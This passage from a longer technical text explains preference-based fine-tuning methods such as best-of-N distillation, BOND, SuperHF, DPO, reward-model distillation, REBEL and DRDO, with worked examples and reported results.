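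Early systems that used this procedure include Anthropic's first helpful and harmless assistant, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. For Llama 2, Meta sampled from its largest chat model and trained both that model and the smaller ones on the highest-scoring responses. Two other methods from 2023, RAFT and ReST, repeat the procedure. RAFT samples again from the updated model after each round of fine-tuning. ReST samples a large dataset, fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score threshold each time, and then samples a new dataset.

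### The best-of-N distribution

A policy that imitated the winners perfectly would produce the best-of-N distribution. Let p≤(y) be the chance that a single sample from the reference model scores no higher than response y, and p<(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. For y to win, all N samples must score no higher than y, but they can't all score lower. If no two different responses tie, then

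π_BoN(y|x) = p≤(y)^N − p<(y)^N

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the same distribution in a longer form. Applied to the earlier example with responses A, B and C, it gives the following results for N = 16, shown beside a reward-tilted distribution with a similar KL divergence:

| | Reference model | Best-of-16 | Reward-tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 1) | 90% | 18.5% | 46.5% |
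| B (reward 2) | 9.99% | 81.3% | 38.1% |
| C (reward 5) | 0.01% | 0.16% | 15.4% |
| Average reward | 1.10 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Win rate against the reference model, ties counting half | 50% | 86% | 73% |

Best-of-16 makes C sixteen times as likely, which is the maximum, because best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N. In 99.84% of cases, the sixteen samples don't include C, so no selection rule could choose it, and the winner provides no information about C. A developer would need an average of about 625 batches of sixteen samples to get one C to train on.

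The reward-tilted distribution has a higher average reward at a lower KL divergence because it depends on how much better C is. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so it gains more by replacing A with B and wins more comparisons. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-N has essentially the best possible win rate against the reference model for its KL divergence.

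That divergence has a simple upper bound:

KL(π_BoN ‖ π_ref) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while the actual value in the example is 1.42. Many papers treated the bound as the exact value until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) disproved this. The bound would be exact if each response were so unlikely that two samples never tied. A response that scores higher than a fraction u of the reference model's responses would then become N · u^(N−1) times as likely, and the logarithm of that factor averages log N − (N − 1)/N over the selected responses.

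In that idealised case, best-of-N beats a single reference sample with probability N/(N + 1), or 94% at N = 16. The bound is only 4.55 nats at N = 256, and for large N each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

Under some conditions, best-of-N closely resembles the reward-tilted distribution. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the two become equivalent for long responses if N grows exponentially with length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-N with a tilted distribution whose β shrinks roughly as 1/√(log N), under strong assumptions. The two differ in the example because C is both very rare and far better than everything else.

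### Weighting samples instead of choosing one

Best-of-16 discards fifteen responses out of sixteen. The soft version, called reward-weighted regression, trains on all of them but gives better ones more weight:

loss = − sum over i of w_i · log π(y_i|x)

w_i = exp(r(x, y_i)/β) / sum over j of exp(r(x, y_j)/β)

The samples come from the reference model, so weighting them by exp(r/β) approximates drawing from the reward-tilted distribution. Suppose sixteen samples contain fourteen As and two Bs. At β = 0.5, each B has 7.4 times the weight of an A, so the two Bs together get 51% of the weight. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the highest-reward response in the sample. When β is very large, the weights become nearly equal and the policy imitates the reference model.

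Unlike best-of-N, this method accounts for how good C is, but only if C is sampled. At β = 0.25, one C has as much weight as 163,000 Bs. Training therefore goes a long time without a C, and then a single one outweighs all the other samples. Practical versions cap the weights to prevent this.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, use such a cap. Their method, DAR, repeatedly samples from the current policy π_t and gives each response the weight

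( π_ref(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(α/(α + β)) · exp( A/(α + β) )

A is the response's score minus the average score for that prompt, rescaled by the spread of scores. The coefficients α and β set the strength of the penalties for distance from the reference model and the current policy, respectively. The first factor lowers the weight of responses that the policy now produces more often than the reference model does.

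In the DAR paper's tests on helpfulness, the method worked best with α + β = 0.05 and a maximum weight of 20. Ignoring the first factor in the weight, a response reaches that maximum when it is 0.15 standard deviations above average and gets a weight of only 0.05 when it is 0.15 below, so the soft weighting is close to a yes-or-no filter.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on scores from a 72-billion-parameter model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the resulting responses with the reference model's. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the average score of the other samples as each sample's baseline.

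| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness | Summary length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% | 146 |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% | 162 |
| Repeated fine-tuning on best-of-N | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% | 409 |
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 250 |

The summarising results are hard to interpret because the two methods with the highest win rates also produced much longer summaries. Length doesn't explain DAR's lead over RLOO on helpfulness, because DAR's responses were slightly shorter there. Repeated best-of-N fine-tuning matched RLOO on helpfulness and harmlessness without using a policy gradient. In a second experiment, with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR scored 8.53 on a test of multi-turn conversation and RLOO scored 8.50, a gap smaller than the uncertainty.

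### BOND

BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, trains a policy to produce in one sample what best-of-N would select from N. Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, start by rewriting the target. If each individual response is unlikely, then apart from rescaling

π_BoN(y|x) ≈ π_ref(y|x) · p≤(y)^(N−1)

The exact formula has an extra factor between 1 and N. Without that factor, it is a reward-tilted distribution with reward log p≤(y) and β = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-16 therefore roughly matches the target distribution of RLHF with that reward and β = 1/15.

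p≤(y) is the response's reward quantile, its rank among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Its logarithm is −4.6 for a response at the bottom 1%, −0.69 at the median and −0.01 at the top 1%, so the new reward mostly discourages bad responses and hardly distinguishes good ones from excellent ones. The new reward also stays the same if the original scores change but their order doesn't.

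Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these features make the reward harder to exploit. The earlier example with D, a rare and worthless response that the reward model rates above everything else, supports this. Best-of-16 would write D only 0.16% of the time, compared with 53% for the reward-tilted distribution at β = 0.5. But using ranks also means it makes almost no difference that C's reward is much higher than B's, because their quantiles are 100% and 99.99%.

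BOND estimates a response's quantile by drawing several responses from the reference model and calculating the share that score no higher than it. With sixteen draws, any response that scores higher than all of them gets an estimate of 100%, no matter how much higher it scores.

BOND combines two measures of how far the policy is from the best-of-N distribution. Minimising the forward divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the best-of-N winners. The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own responses, and its gradient is a policy gradient with the quantile-based reward.

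They punish different mistakes. In the example, a policy that always writes B has a backward divergence of only 0.21, because best-of-16 usually picks B as well. Its forward divergence is infinite, because it never writes A and best-of-16 sometimes does. Training on the forward divergence can therefore spread the policy too widely, while training on the backward one can narrow it too much. The loss is a weighted average:

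loss = (1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

In a summarising experiment with N = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that weighting the two divergences equally (w = 1/2) lowered both. Equal weighting reached quantiles about as high as training on the backward divergence alone, while training on the forward divergence alone reached lower quantiles.

A large N needs many samples and very accurate quantiles. BOND avoids this by repeating a small step. Taking the best of two from a policy that already produces best-of-two responses is the same as taking the best of four from the original, so M perfect rounds amount to best-of-2^M. The practical algorithm, J-BOND, takes each best-of-two from an anchor, a copy of the policy that trails behind it:

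1. Draw one response from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Train the policy to imitate the better of the anchor's responses.
3. Give the policy's own response a reward of −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise. Use this reward in a policy-gradient update with a KL penalty towards the anchor.
4. Move the anchor's parameters a small part of the way, for example 2%, towards the policy's.

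The value −log 16 makes the crude reward correct on average for a median response. A median response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5.

In theory, the moving anchor could make C a likely response, since fourteen perfect rounds amount to best-of-16,384 sampling, which produces C 81% of the time. But each round doubles C's probability only if the policy matches the best-of-two distribution exactly, and J-BOND draws only a few samples per prompt. Until one of those samples is C, C's probability can rise only through updates on other responses.

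On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than ordinary policy-gradient training did at any of four values of β from 0.001 to 1. The best J-BOND checkpoint scored 54.2% on GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems) and 31.2% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), compared with 45.4% and 26.6% for the best policy-gradient checkpoint. Response quality differed much less. When a Gemini judge compared each checkpoint's responses with those of three other models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, J-BOND's average rating was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 models.

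A moving anchor also removes the limit on optimisation that a fixed N sets. The score keeps rising as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the developer still has to stop training before over-optimisation begins.

### Variational best-of-N, BoNBoN and WIND

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, developed much the same idea at the same time but used only the backward divergence and a fixed reference model. Their method, vBoN, comes close to maximising

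(N − 1) · (average log quantile of the policy's responses) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

N is a parameter in this objective, so raising it from 10 to 100 takes no extra sampling. Estimating the quantiles does require samples, and the paper's main experiments drew 200 per prompt before training. A response that beats all 200 gets the same estimated quantile whether it is better than 99.5% or 99.99% of what the reference model writes, and increasing N can't recover that difference.

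The first test trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. Amini and colleagues ran each method with a range of settings and looked for the runs that offered the best trade-offs, meaning that no other run had both a higher result and a lower KL divergence. These are each method's shares of those runs:

| Method | Best trade-offs between win rate and KL | Best trade-offs between average reward and KL |
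|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all four. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the samples it selected gave a poor trade-off. This poor result agrees with BOND's weak results from the forward divergence alone, and suggests that the choice of loss matters even when the target is the same.

On summaries of Reddit posts, vBoN clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at higher ones. Best-of-N again did best, so the trained policy did not fully reproduce the procedure it was trained to imitate. A larger reward model scored the summaries, so the test doesn't show whether people would agree.

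BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, trains on the worst of the N responses as well as the best, whereas rejection sampling discards the worst. Its loss combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best response with a term that widens the gap between the policy's probabilities for the best and worst responses towards a target set by N. BoNBoN did poorly in tests by Amini and colleagues, who developed a competing method, especially at high temperatures.

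*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium of a game between two policies, each trying to write responses that score at least as high as the other's. At the equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing. If each round also mixes in some of the reference model, repeated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty.

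That game scores the policies by the logarithm of a win rate, which is hard to estimate from samples. WIND uses the win rate itself. The two games have nearly the same solution when the penalty is weak, and WIND's game has a single equilibrium whenever there is a penalty. Yang and colleagues report that WIND matched or beat J-BOND and other methods while using less sampling and training time.

Without mixing, the policy in the three-response example would in theory end up always writing C. If the reward model wrongly ranks D highest, the policy would end up always writing D. A single round of best-of-16 protects the policy from rare scoring errors, but enough perfect rounds would remove that protection.

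### SuperHF and the role of reinforcement learning

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, asked which part of RLHF does the work. They proposed that the reward model is crucial, because it extends human judgements to new responses, and that PPO may be unnecessary. Their method samples sixteen responses from the current policy, keeps the best, takes one training step on it, and repeats with the updated policy. The loss is

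loss = −log π(y_best|x) + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The penalty is computed in the opposite direction from the usual one, averaging over the reference model's responses, so it becomes large if the policy stops writing things the reference model often writes. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached the highest scores but gave very similar answers to different prompts. With β = 0.35, the policy scored slightly lower and its answers stayed almost as varied as the starting model's.

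SuperHF, the simpler method, was much easier to run than PPO. In sweeps over training settings, the reward rose in 85.4% of SuperHF runs and 15.0% of PPO runs, and 37% of PPO runs diverged. Once Mukobi and colleagues had found good settings for each, the two were about equally stable across twenty random seeds, so the difference was mainly that PPO was harder to tune. They spent months adapting open-source PPO code, and a team with more PPO experience might have seen a smaller gap. SuperHF also took about six times as long to train as PPO.

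When both started from a model fine-tuned on instructions, SuperHF scored higher than PPO, and both scored higher than best-of-16 sampling from that model. SuperHF also reduced the starting model's calibration error from 0.0081 to 0.0050, while PPO increased it to 0.0102. The scores came from a second reward model trained on different prompts, but it agreed closely with the one used in training, so it was a weak check for over-optimisation.

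In GPT-4's evaluations, SuperHF had the highest overall rating of eight models, but it lost its direct comparison with a model that Mukobi and colleagues had fine-tuned, without a reward model, on about 50,000 responses people preferred. That loss counts against the claim that the reward model is the crucial part. The comparison with PPO is better evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that PPO is replaceable. But SuperHF trains on fresh samples from its own policy, so its results don't show that training on a fixed set of top-scoring samples would work as well.

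### When selection becomes a policy gradient

A little algebra shows how close SuperHF is to reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy takes one step towards the best of N samples that it has just written. If ties are negligible, the average direction of that step is

average over y ∼ π of [ N · p≤(y)^(N−1) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

where the quantile is now measured against the policy's own responses. This is a policy gradient in which the reward is N · p≤(y)^(N−1). With N = 2, the reward is simply twice the quantile. Subtracting a baseline would make the step less noisy but would not change its average direction.

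The methods differ more when the developer takes many steps on one batch, because the samples then come from an older version of the policy and training is no longer on-policy. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a single batch is the extreme case. RAFT, DAR, J-BOND and SuperHF all resample during training, so they explore passively, as PPO does, and lose much of the simplicity of collecting a dataset once.

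The one-batch version remains in use because it is simple and stable. Lambert still teaches it as a strong baseline before full RLHF, though he is puzzled that no one has published a fully open reproduction with a reward model. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Seamus, Raman and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical comparison of fine-tuning on good responses with leaving the model unchanged and training a reward model for best-of-N. In a simplified task of generating strings of bits, fine-tuning learns faster than best-of-N as responses get longer, provided the model can represent the correct answer. If it can't, the better choice depends on how it falls short.

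In 2025, DeepSeek used selection to transfer the results of reinforcement learning to a new model. While building R1, it sampled solutions from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and kept only the good ones. It then fine-tuned the original base model on about 600,000 of these solutions and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, before a final round of reinforcement learning. The base model could learn from solutions it would rarely have written itself, because a different policy had generated them.

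## Training on reward differences between responses

Best-of-N training uses the reward model only to choose which responses the policy should imitate. The difference between two responses' scores can also provide an exact target for how far training should shift the odds between them.

If you solve the reward-tilted formula for the reward, as in the account of XPO, you get β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a constant, β · log Z(x), that is the same for every response to a prompt. The constant cancels when you subtract one response's reward from another's:

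r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · [ log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ]

In the running example, the reference model writes A (reward 1) 90% of the time and B (reward 2) 9.99% of the time, so the log odds of B against A start at log(0.0999/0.9) ≈ −2.2. At β = 0.25, the reward gap of 1 raises them by 1/0.25 = 4, to about 1.8, which makes B about six times as likely as A. Training can aim for these target log odds using the two rewards and the probabilities of A and B under the policy and the reference model, without computing Z(x).

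### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this equation to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss, which XPO builds on, is the reward-model loss with the right-hand side above in place of the reward and the policy in training in place of π*. β times the policy's log probability ratio then serves as the score. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function matches some policy's implied rewards up to a constant for each prompt. The substitution therefore loses nothing important, since those constants affect neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

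Each update raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with weight

β · σ( implied reward of y_l − implied reward of y_w )

As in reward-model training, pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide gap get little weight. In the paper's experiments, training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

In the original method, the reference model writes both responses and people compare them. Developers often reuse public comparisons instead. If the model that wrote those responses isn't available, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues approximate it by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses, and use the result as the reference.

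### Why the implied rewards can grow without limit

Suppose 100 labellers compare B with A and 73 choose B. The average DPO loss is lowest when the implied reward gap is about 1, because that gap corresponds to a 73% win rate. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If the single labeller chose B, the observed win rate is 100%, which no finite gap can match, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

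In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per response and a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair. A larger β can slow the growth but doesn't stop it, because the loss has no minimum at any finite gap. Real language models share parameters between responses, but they have billions of parameters and far fewer labels, so Fisch and colleagues expect the same kind of overfitting in typical datasets.

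The gap between the two responses can grow even as the preferred one becomes less likely. Suppose both start at 1%, then the preferred response falls to 0.001% and the rejected one to 0.0000001%. The DPO loss has fallen, because the preferred response is now 10,000 times as likely as the rejected one. But the preferred response is also 1,000 times less likely than it was, and nearly all of the original 2% has gone to responses outside the pair. In the simplified setting, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the losing responses fall to zero and those of the winning responses stay above zero, even if almost all the probability ends up on text outside the dataset.

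Fisch and colleagues show where the probability can go by analysing a policy that picks each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and a labeller prefers "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The sentences differ only in "cat" and "dog", so DPO makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely, but its loss doesn't stop "the" and "sat" from becoming less likely too. Once "cat" is a hundred times as likely as each of those two words, the policy writes "cat cat cat" 94% of the time. It writes "the cat sat" about once in 10,000 attempts, down from once in 64 at the start. A real language model takes word order into account, so it may not fail this way, but the example shows why pairs of nearly identical responses are risky.

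### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a target from a reward model. Their loss for a pair is

loss = ( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] − β · [ log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ] )²

The first bracket is the gap between the reward model's scores, and the rest is the gap implied by the policy. For A and B at β = 0.25, with a single label in favour of B, the two losses compare as follows:

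| Implied gap, B minus A | Odds of B against A | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 330 to 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 990,000 to 1 | 0.02 | 9 |

DPO continues past the correct gap of 1, while distillation pulls the policy back if it overshoots.

A reward model trained on the same single labels could have the same problem, because its loss also keeps falling as the gaps between its scores widen. So distillation depends on training the reward model sensibly. Fisch and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model is easier to regularise, and its scores are at least finite. It can also learn from similar pairs that a comparison was close, even if the one person who labelled it had to pick a winner.

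The method is almost as simple to run as DPO. The reward model scores every response once, before policy training starts, which is much faster than generating new responses. The reward model can be larger than the policy because it isn't needed after training. Once a developer has a reward model, they can add any number of unlabelled pairs.

### Several reward models and biased data

Matching a reward model's scores also copies its mistakes. The pessimistic version of distillation uses a family of plausible reward models and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable one:

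maximise over π the minimum over i of [ average of r_i over π − average of r_i over π_ref − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Subtracting the reference model's average score keeps a reward model from being treated as more pessimistic just because all its scores are low. If one reward model scores B 1 point above A and another scores it 4 points above, the best pessimistic policy follows the first. Fisch and colleagues warn that a family of reward models may not contain a good one if it is too small. If the family is too varied, the policy has to stay near its starting point, because at least one member will give any change a lower score.

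They prove that the solution is the reward-tilted policy, among those the family allows, with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π). (Strictly, the proof needs the family to include weighted averages of its members.) This leads to a practical loss:

loss = smallest distillation loss under any of the reward models + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

For each small batch, the policy only has to match the reward model it already fits best. The second term averages over the reference model's responses, which keeps the policy from making the reference model's usual responses too unlikely. This term also helps with a single reward model or ordinary DPO. In the paper's measurements, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell less when the term was included.

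To test robustness to biased data, Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, treated its scores as the true reward, and relabelled every pair with it. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the longer summary winning 20% of the time in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. Every label was still correct, but a policy trained on the 20% set could easily learn that shorter summaries are better.

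They compared distillation and the pessimistic methods with DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation), an earlier fix that gives every pair the same finite target gap. One of their methods, e-DPO, used five reward models trained on subsets in which longer summaries won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. On biased data, distillation achieved significantly higher true rewards than DPO and IPO, especially in its pessimistic form. On unbiased data, the improvements were modest.

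The ensemble was particularly useful when the training set favoured short summaries. In that case, the policy mostly matched reward models whose training data had favoured long ones. When the training set favoured long summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models trained on data that favoured short ones. This suggests that the ensemble worked by offsetting the bias. But the experimenters knew that length was the problem and built the ensemble from reward models that treated length differently. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a dataset can't do this, and five reward models with the same bias wouldn't correct it.

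IPO's uniform target has a different drawback. Suppose labellers prefer y₃ to y₂ and y₂ to y₁, and the target gap for each pair is 1. Meeting both targets puts y₃ 2 points above y₁. If the dataset also includes a comparison in which labellers prefer y₃ to y₁, the target for that gap is 1 as well. The best compromise shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.33, so further evidence that y₃ is better than y₁ reduces the gap between them. Scores from a single reward model can't conflict like this, because the gap between y₃ and y₁ is always the sum of the other two.

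*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes two errors that chance can cause in a fixed preference dataset: poor responses can look better than they are, and decent ones can look worse. Pessimism mainly protects against the first error. It can make the second worse by holding the policy back from a good response that one reward model happens to score low.

### REBEL

The same squared loss can also train a policy on fresh samples. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, measure each change from the current policy, π_t, instead of from a fixed reference model. In every round, the algorithm does the following:

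1. Draw one response, y, from the current policy and another, y′, either from the current policy or from a fixed dataset.
2. Score both with the reward model.
3. Choose the next policy to minimise the loss below, summed over all the pairs from this round.

loss = ( (1/η) · [ log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) ] − [ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] )²

The step size η corresponds to 1/β. A perfect round multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · r) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so four perfect rounds with η = 1 have the same effect as one reward-tilt at β = 0.25. More rounds would move the policy further from the original model, unless the reward includes a penalty for moving away from it.

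REBEL is a reinforcement learning algorithm, although its loss looks like one from supervised learning. Gao, Chang and colleagues show that a single approximate step on this loss gives the natural policy gradient, an older method that limits how far each update changes the policy's probabilities. REBEL explores passively, as PPO does, but doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

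One experiment in the REBEL paper isolates the benefit of training on score gaps instead of binary labels. It compares REBEL with a version of DPO that also samples from the current policy and uses the same reward model, but keeps only which response scored higher. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, it preferred REBEL's summaries 55.1% of the time and this DPO version's 47.2% of the time. With 2.8-billion-parameter models, the rates were 70.2% and 63.1%. The standard deviations across three seeds were about 1.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. REBEL's policies moved slightly further from the supervised model, which may explain some of the difference.

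The advantage was smaller in a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The starting model wrote five responses per prompt, and both methods trained on the best and worst of them. Because all the responses came from the starting model, one round of REBEL amounted to ordinary reward-model distillation.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
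| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0 |
| REBEL, one round | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5 |
| REBEL, two rounds | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4 |
| REBEL, three rounds | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0 |

Training on the score gaps with the same pairs improved only the length-adjusted AlpacaEval result by more than a point. A second round with fresh samples raised both AlpacaEval results but lowered the Arena-Hard score.

### The ratio-matching view

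DPO and REBEL can both be described as matching ratios. Taking the exponential of the equation for reward differences gives

exp( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) = [ ( π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) ) / ( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ]^β

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the left side is the odds that y₁ wins a comparison. For B against A, these odds are 2.7. Training multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by 55, so the right side is 55 to the power 0.25, which is also 2.7.

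*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives DPO by matching the policy's ratio to one estimated from labels. According to *BSO* (2026), DPO does this by logistic regression, one of a large family of methods for estimating ratios. In *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*, Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda derive REBEL in the same framework, but get the ratio to match from the reward model's scores.

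In another experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained offline with REBEL on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons reached twice the reward margin of one trained with DPO. If "reward margin" has its usual meaning, the implied reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, then a larger margin is poor evidence of better answers. This is because DPO's problem is that the gap can grow too large, and REBEL's gap depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

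*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. One version uses a set of candidates for each prompt instead of just a pair. It turns their rewards into shares that add up to 1 and trains the model so that its implied rewards give the same shares. Z(x) cancels here too, because every candidate has the same prompt.

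### DRDO

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) addresses pairs of responses that are nearly tied. The researchers found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. If a dataset names a winner anyway, DPO treats that preference as certain, even though the choice may have been random.

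Their method, DRDO (direct reward distillation and policy-optimisation), first trains a reward model, the "oracle", on the preference data. It then trains the policy on the same fixed pairs, without a reference model. The policy has an extra output layer that predicts a reward, r̂, for each response, and the loss is

loss = ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − (r̂₁ − r̂₂) )² − α · (1 − p_w)^γ · log( π(y_w|x) / (1 − π(y_l|x)) )

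where r is the oracle's score, α and γ are constants, and p_w = σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ). The weight (1 − p_w)^γ is small for pairs in which the policy already strongly favours the winner.

This method is distillation in a weaker sense than the others. The squared term trains the extra output layer, which doesn't generate the policy's text, so the term affects that text only through the network layers shared with the text output. The second term trains the text probabilities directly. Because the probability of any long response is close to zero, 1 − π(y_l|x) is almost exactly 1. The second term is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, and the rejected response affects it mainly through the weight.

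Still, both parts seem to help. When GPT-4o compared summaries of 40 news articles, it picked the full method's summary over one from a version without the squared term 85% of the time, and over one from a version with only the squared term 90% of the time.

The main results are harder to interpret. After training on Reddit summaries and testing on news articles, DRDO beat e-DPO in 78% of GPT-4o's comparisons and DPO in 81%. But human-written summaries beat DRDO's 52.8% of the time and e-DPO's 54.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that DRDO would beat e-DPO only about 52% of the time. The 78% may reflect a small but consistent difference between the two methods' summaries, such as brevity, that mattered less when one of the summaries was human-written. On AlpacaEval, DRDO beat both methods about 62% of the time. It also did well on UltraFeedback, but the judge there was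 the oracle used to train it.

The methods differ in the data they need:

| Method | Data for policy training | New samples from the current policy? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs, each with a human choice | No |
| Reward-model distillation | Fixed pairs with scores; no human choice needed for each pair | No |
| Pessimistic distillation | The same, with scores from one or more reward models, plus samples from the reference model | No |
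| REBEL | Prompts and a reward model; one response in each pair can come from a fixed dataset | Yes, every round |
| DRDO | Fixed pairs with both human choices and scores | No |

### Responses outside the pairs

Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising the distillation loss gives exactly the policy that RLHF aims for, provided the pairs cover every possible response. No real dataset comes close to that. Suppose it contains only A and B. At β = 0.25, any policy that writes B six times as often as A has a loss of zero, including all of these:

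| Policy | A | B | C | Gibberish | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C stays rare | 14% | 86% | 0.01% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Probability drifts to gibberish | 0.14% | 0.86% | 0.0001% | 99% | 6.1 |
| True optimum | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.3% | 0% | 6.4 |

The loss is the same for each of them, so the outcome depends on how updates for A and B affect other responses. If the policy had a separate parameter for each response, C would stay at about 0.01%. In a neural network, the same parameters affect every response, so C, D or gibberish could become more likely without changing the loss.

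The pessimistic penalty, shown in the last column, favours the first policy. It prevents the drift to gibberish, but it penalises the true optimum even more heavily, because a policy that writes C nearly every time rarely writes what the reference model usually writes.

REBEL's fresh samples provide a different safeguard. If the policy drifts towards gibberish in one round, it samples gibberish in the next, and a competent reward model scores it low. This doesn't help the policy find C, which it still has to sample first. Gao, Chang and colleagues prove that REBEL's shortfall in average reward, compared with any other policy, is at most on the order of

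√(1/T) + √(C_μ · ε)

after T rounds. Here ε is the average squared error in fitting the reward gaps, and C_μ is the largest ratio between the other policy's probability for a response and that of the distribution supplying y′. If the reference model supplies y′ and the other policy always writes C, this ratio is 10,000. Ignoring constants, ε would have to be below one in a million to keep the second term under 0.1.

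If someone else writes C, a fixed dataset can include it, and the policy can learn from it without ever having sampled it. The reward gap between C and B is 3, so distilling on that pair at β = 0.25 raises the log odds of C against B from −6.9 to 5.1. But if the dataset contains D, which the reward model wrongly scores at 6, distillation raises the log odds of D against B from −6.9 to 9.1. Without fresh comparisons, nothing in training corrects the mistake.

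## Reward labels in the prompt and token-by-token teachers

In reward-conditioned training, a reward model labels each piece of training text, and the language model learns to predict the text that follows each label. Users then put the high-reward label in the prompt to generate high-reward text. Alternatively, developers can turn the reward into a teacher model that provides a target probability for every token. Both methods avoid searching for high-reward responses by trial and error, but they depend on someone having already found such responses.

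### Training on labelled text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels from the start of pretraining. They scored every sentence or line of code with an automatic checker, then put a "good" marker before segments above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction, then had it generate text after the good marker. Marking each segment worked much better than marking whole documents.

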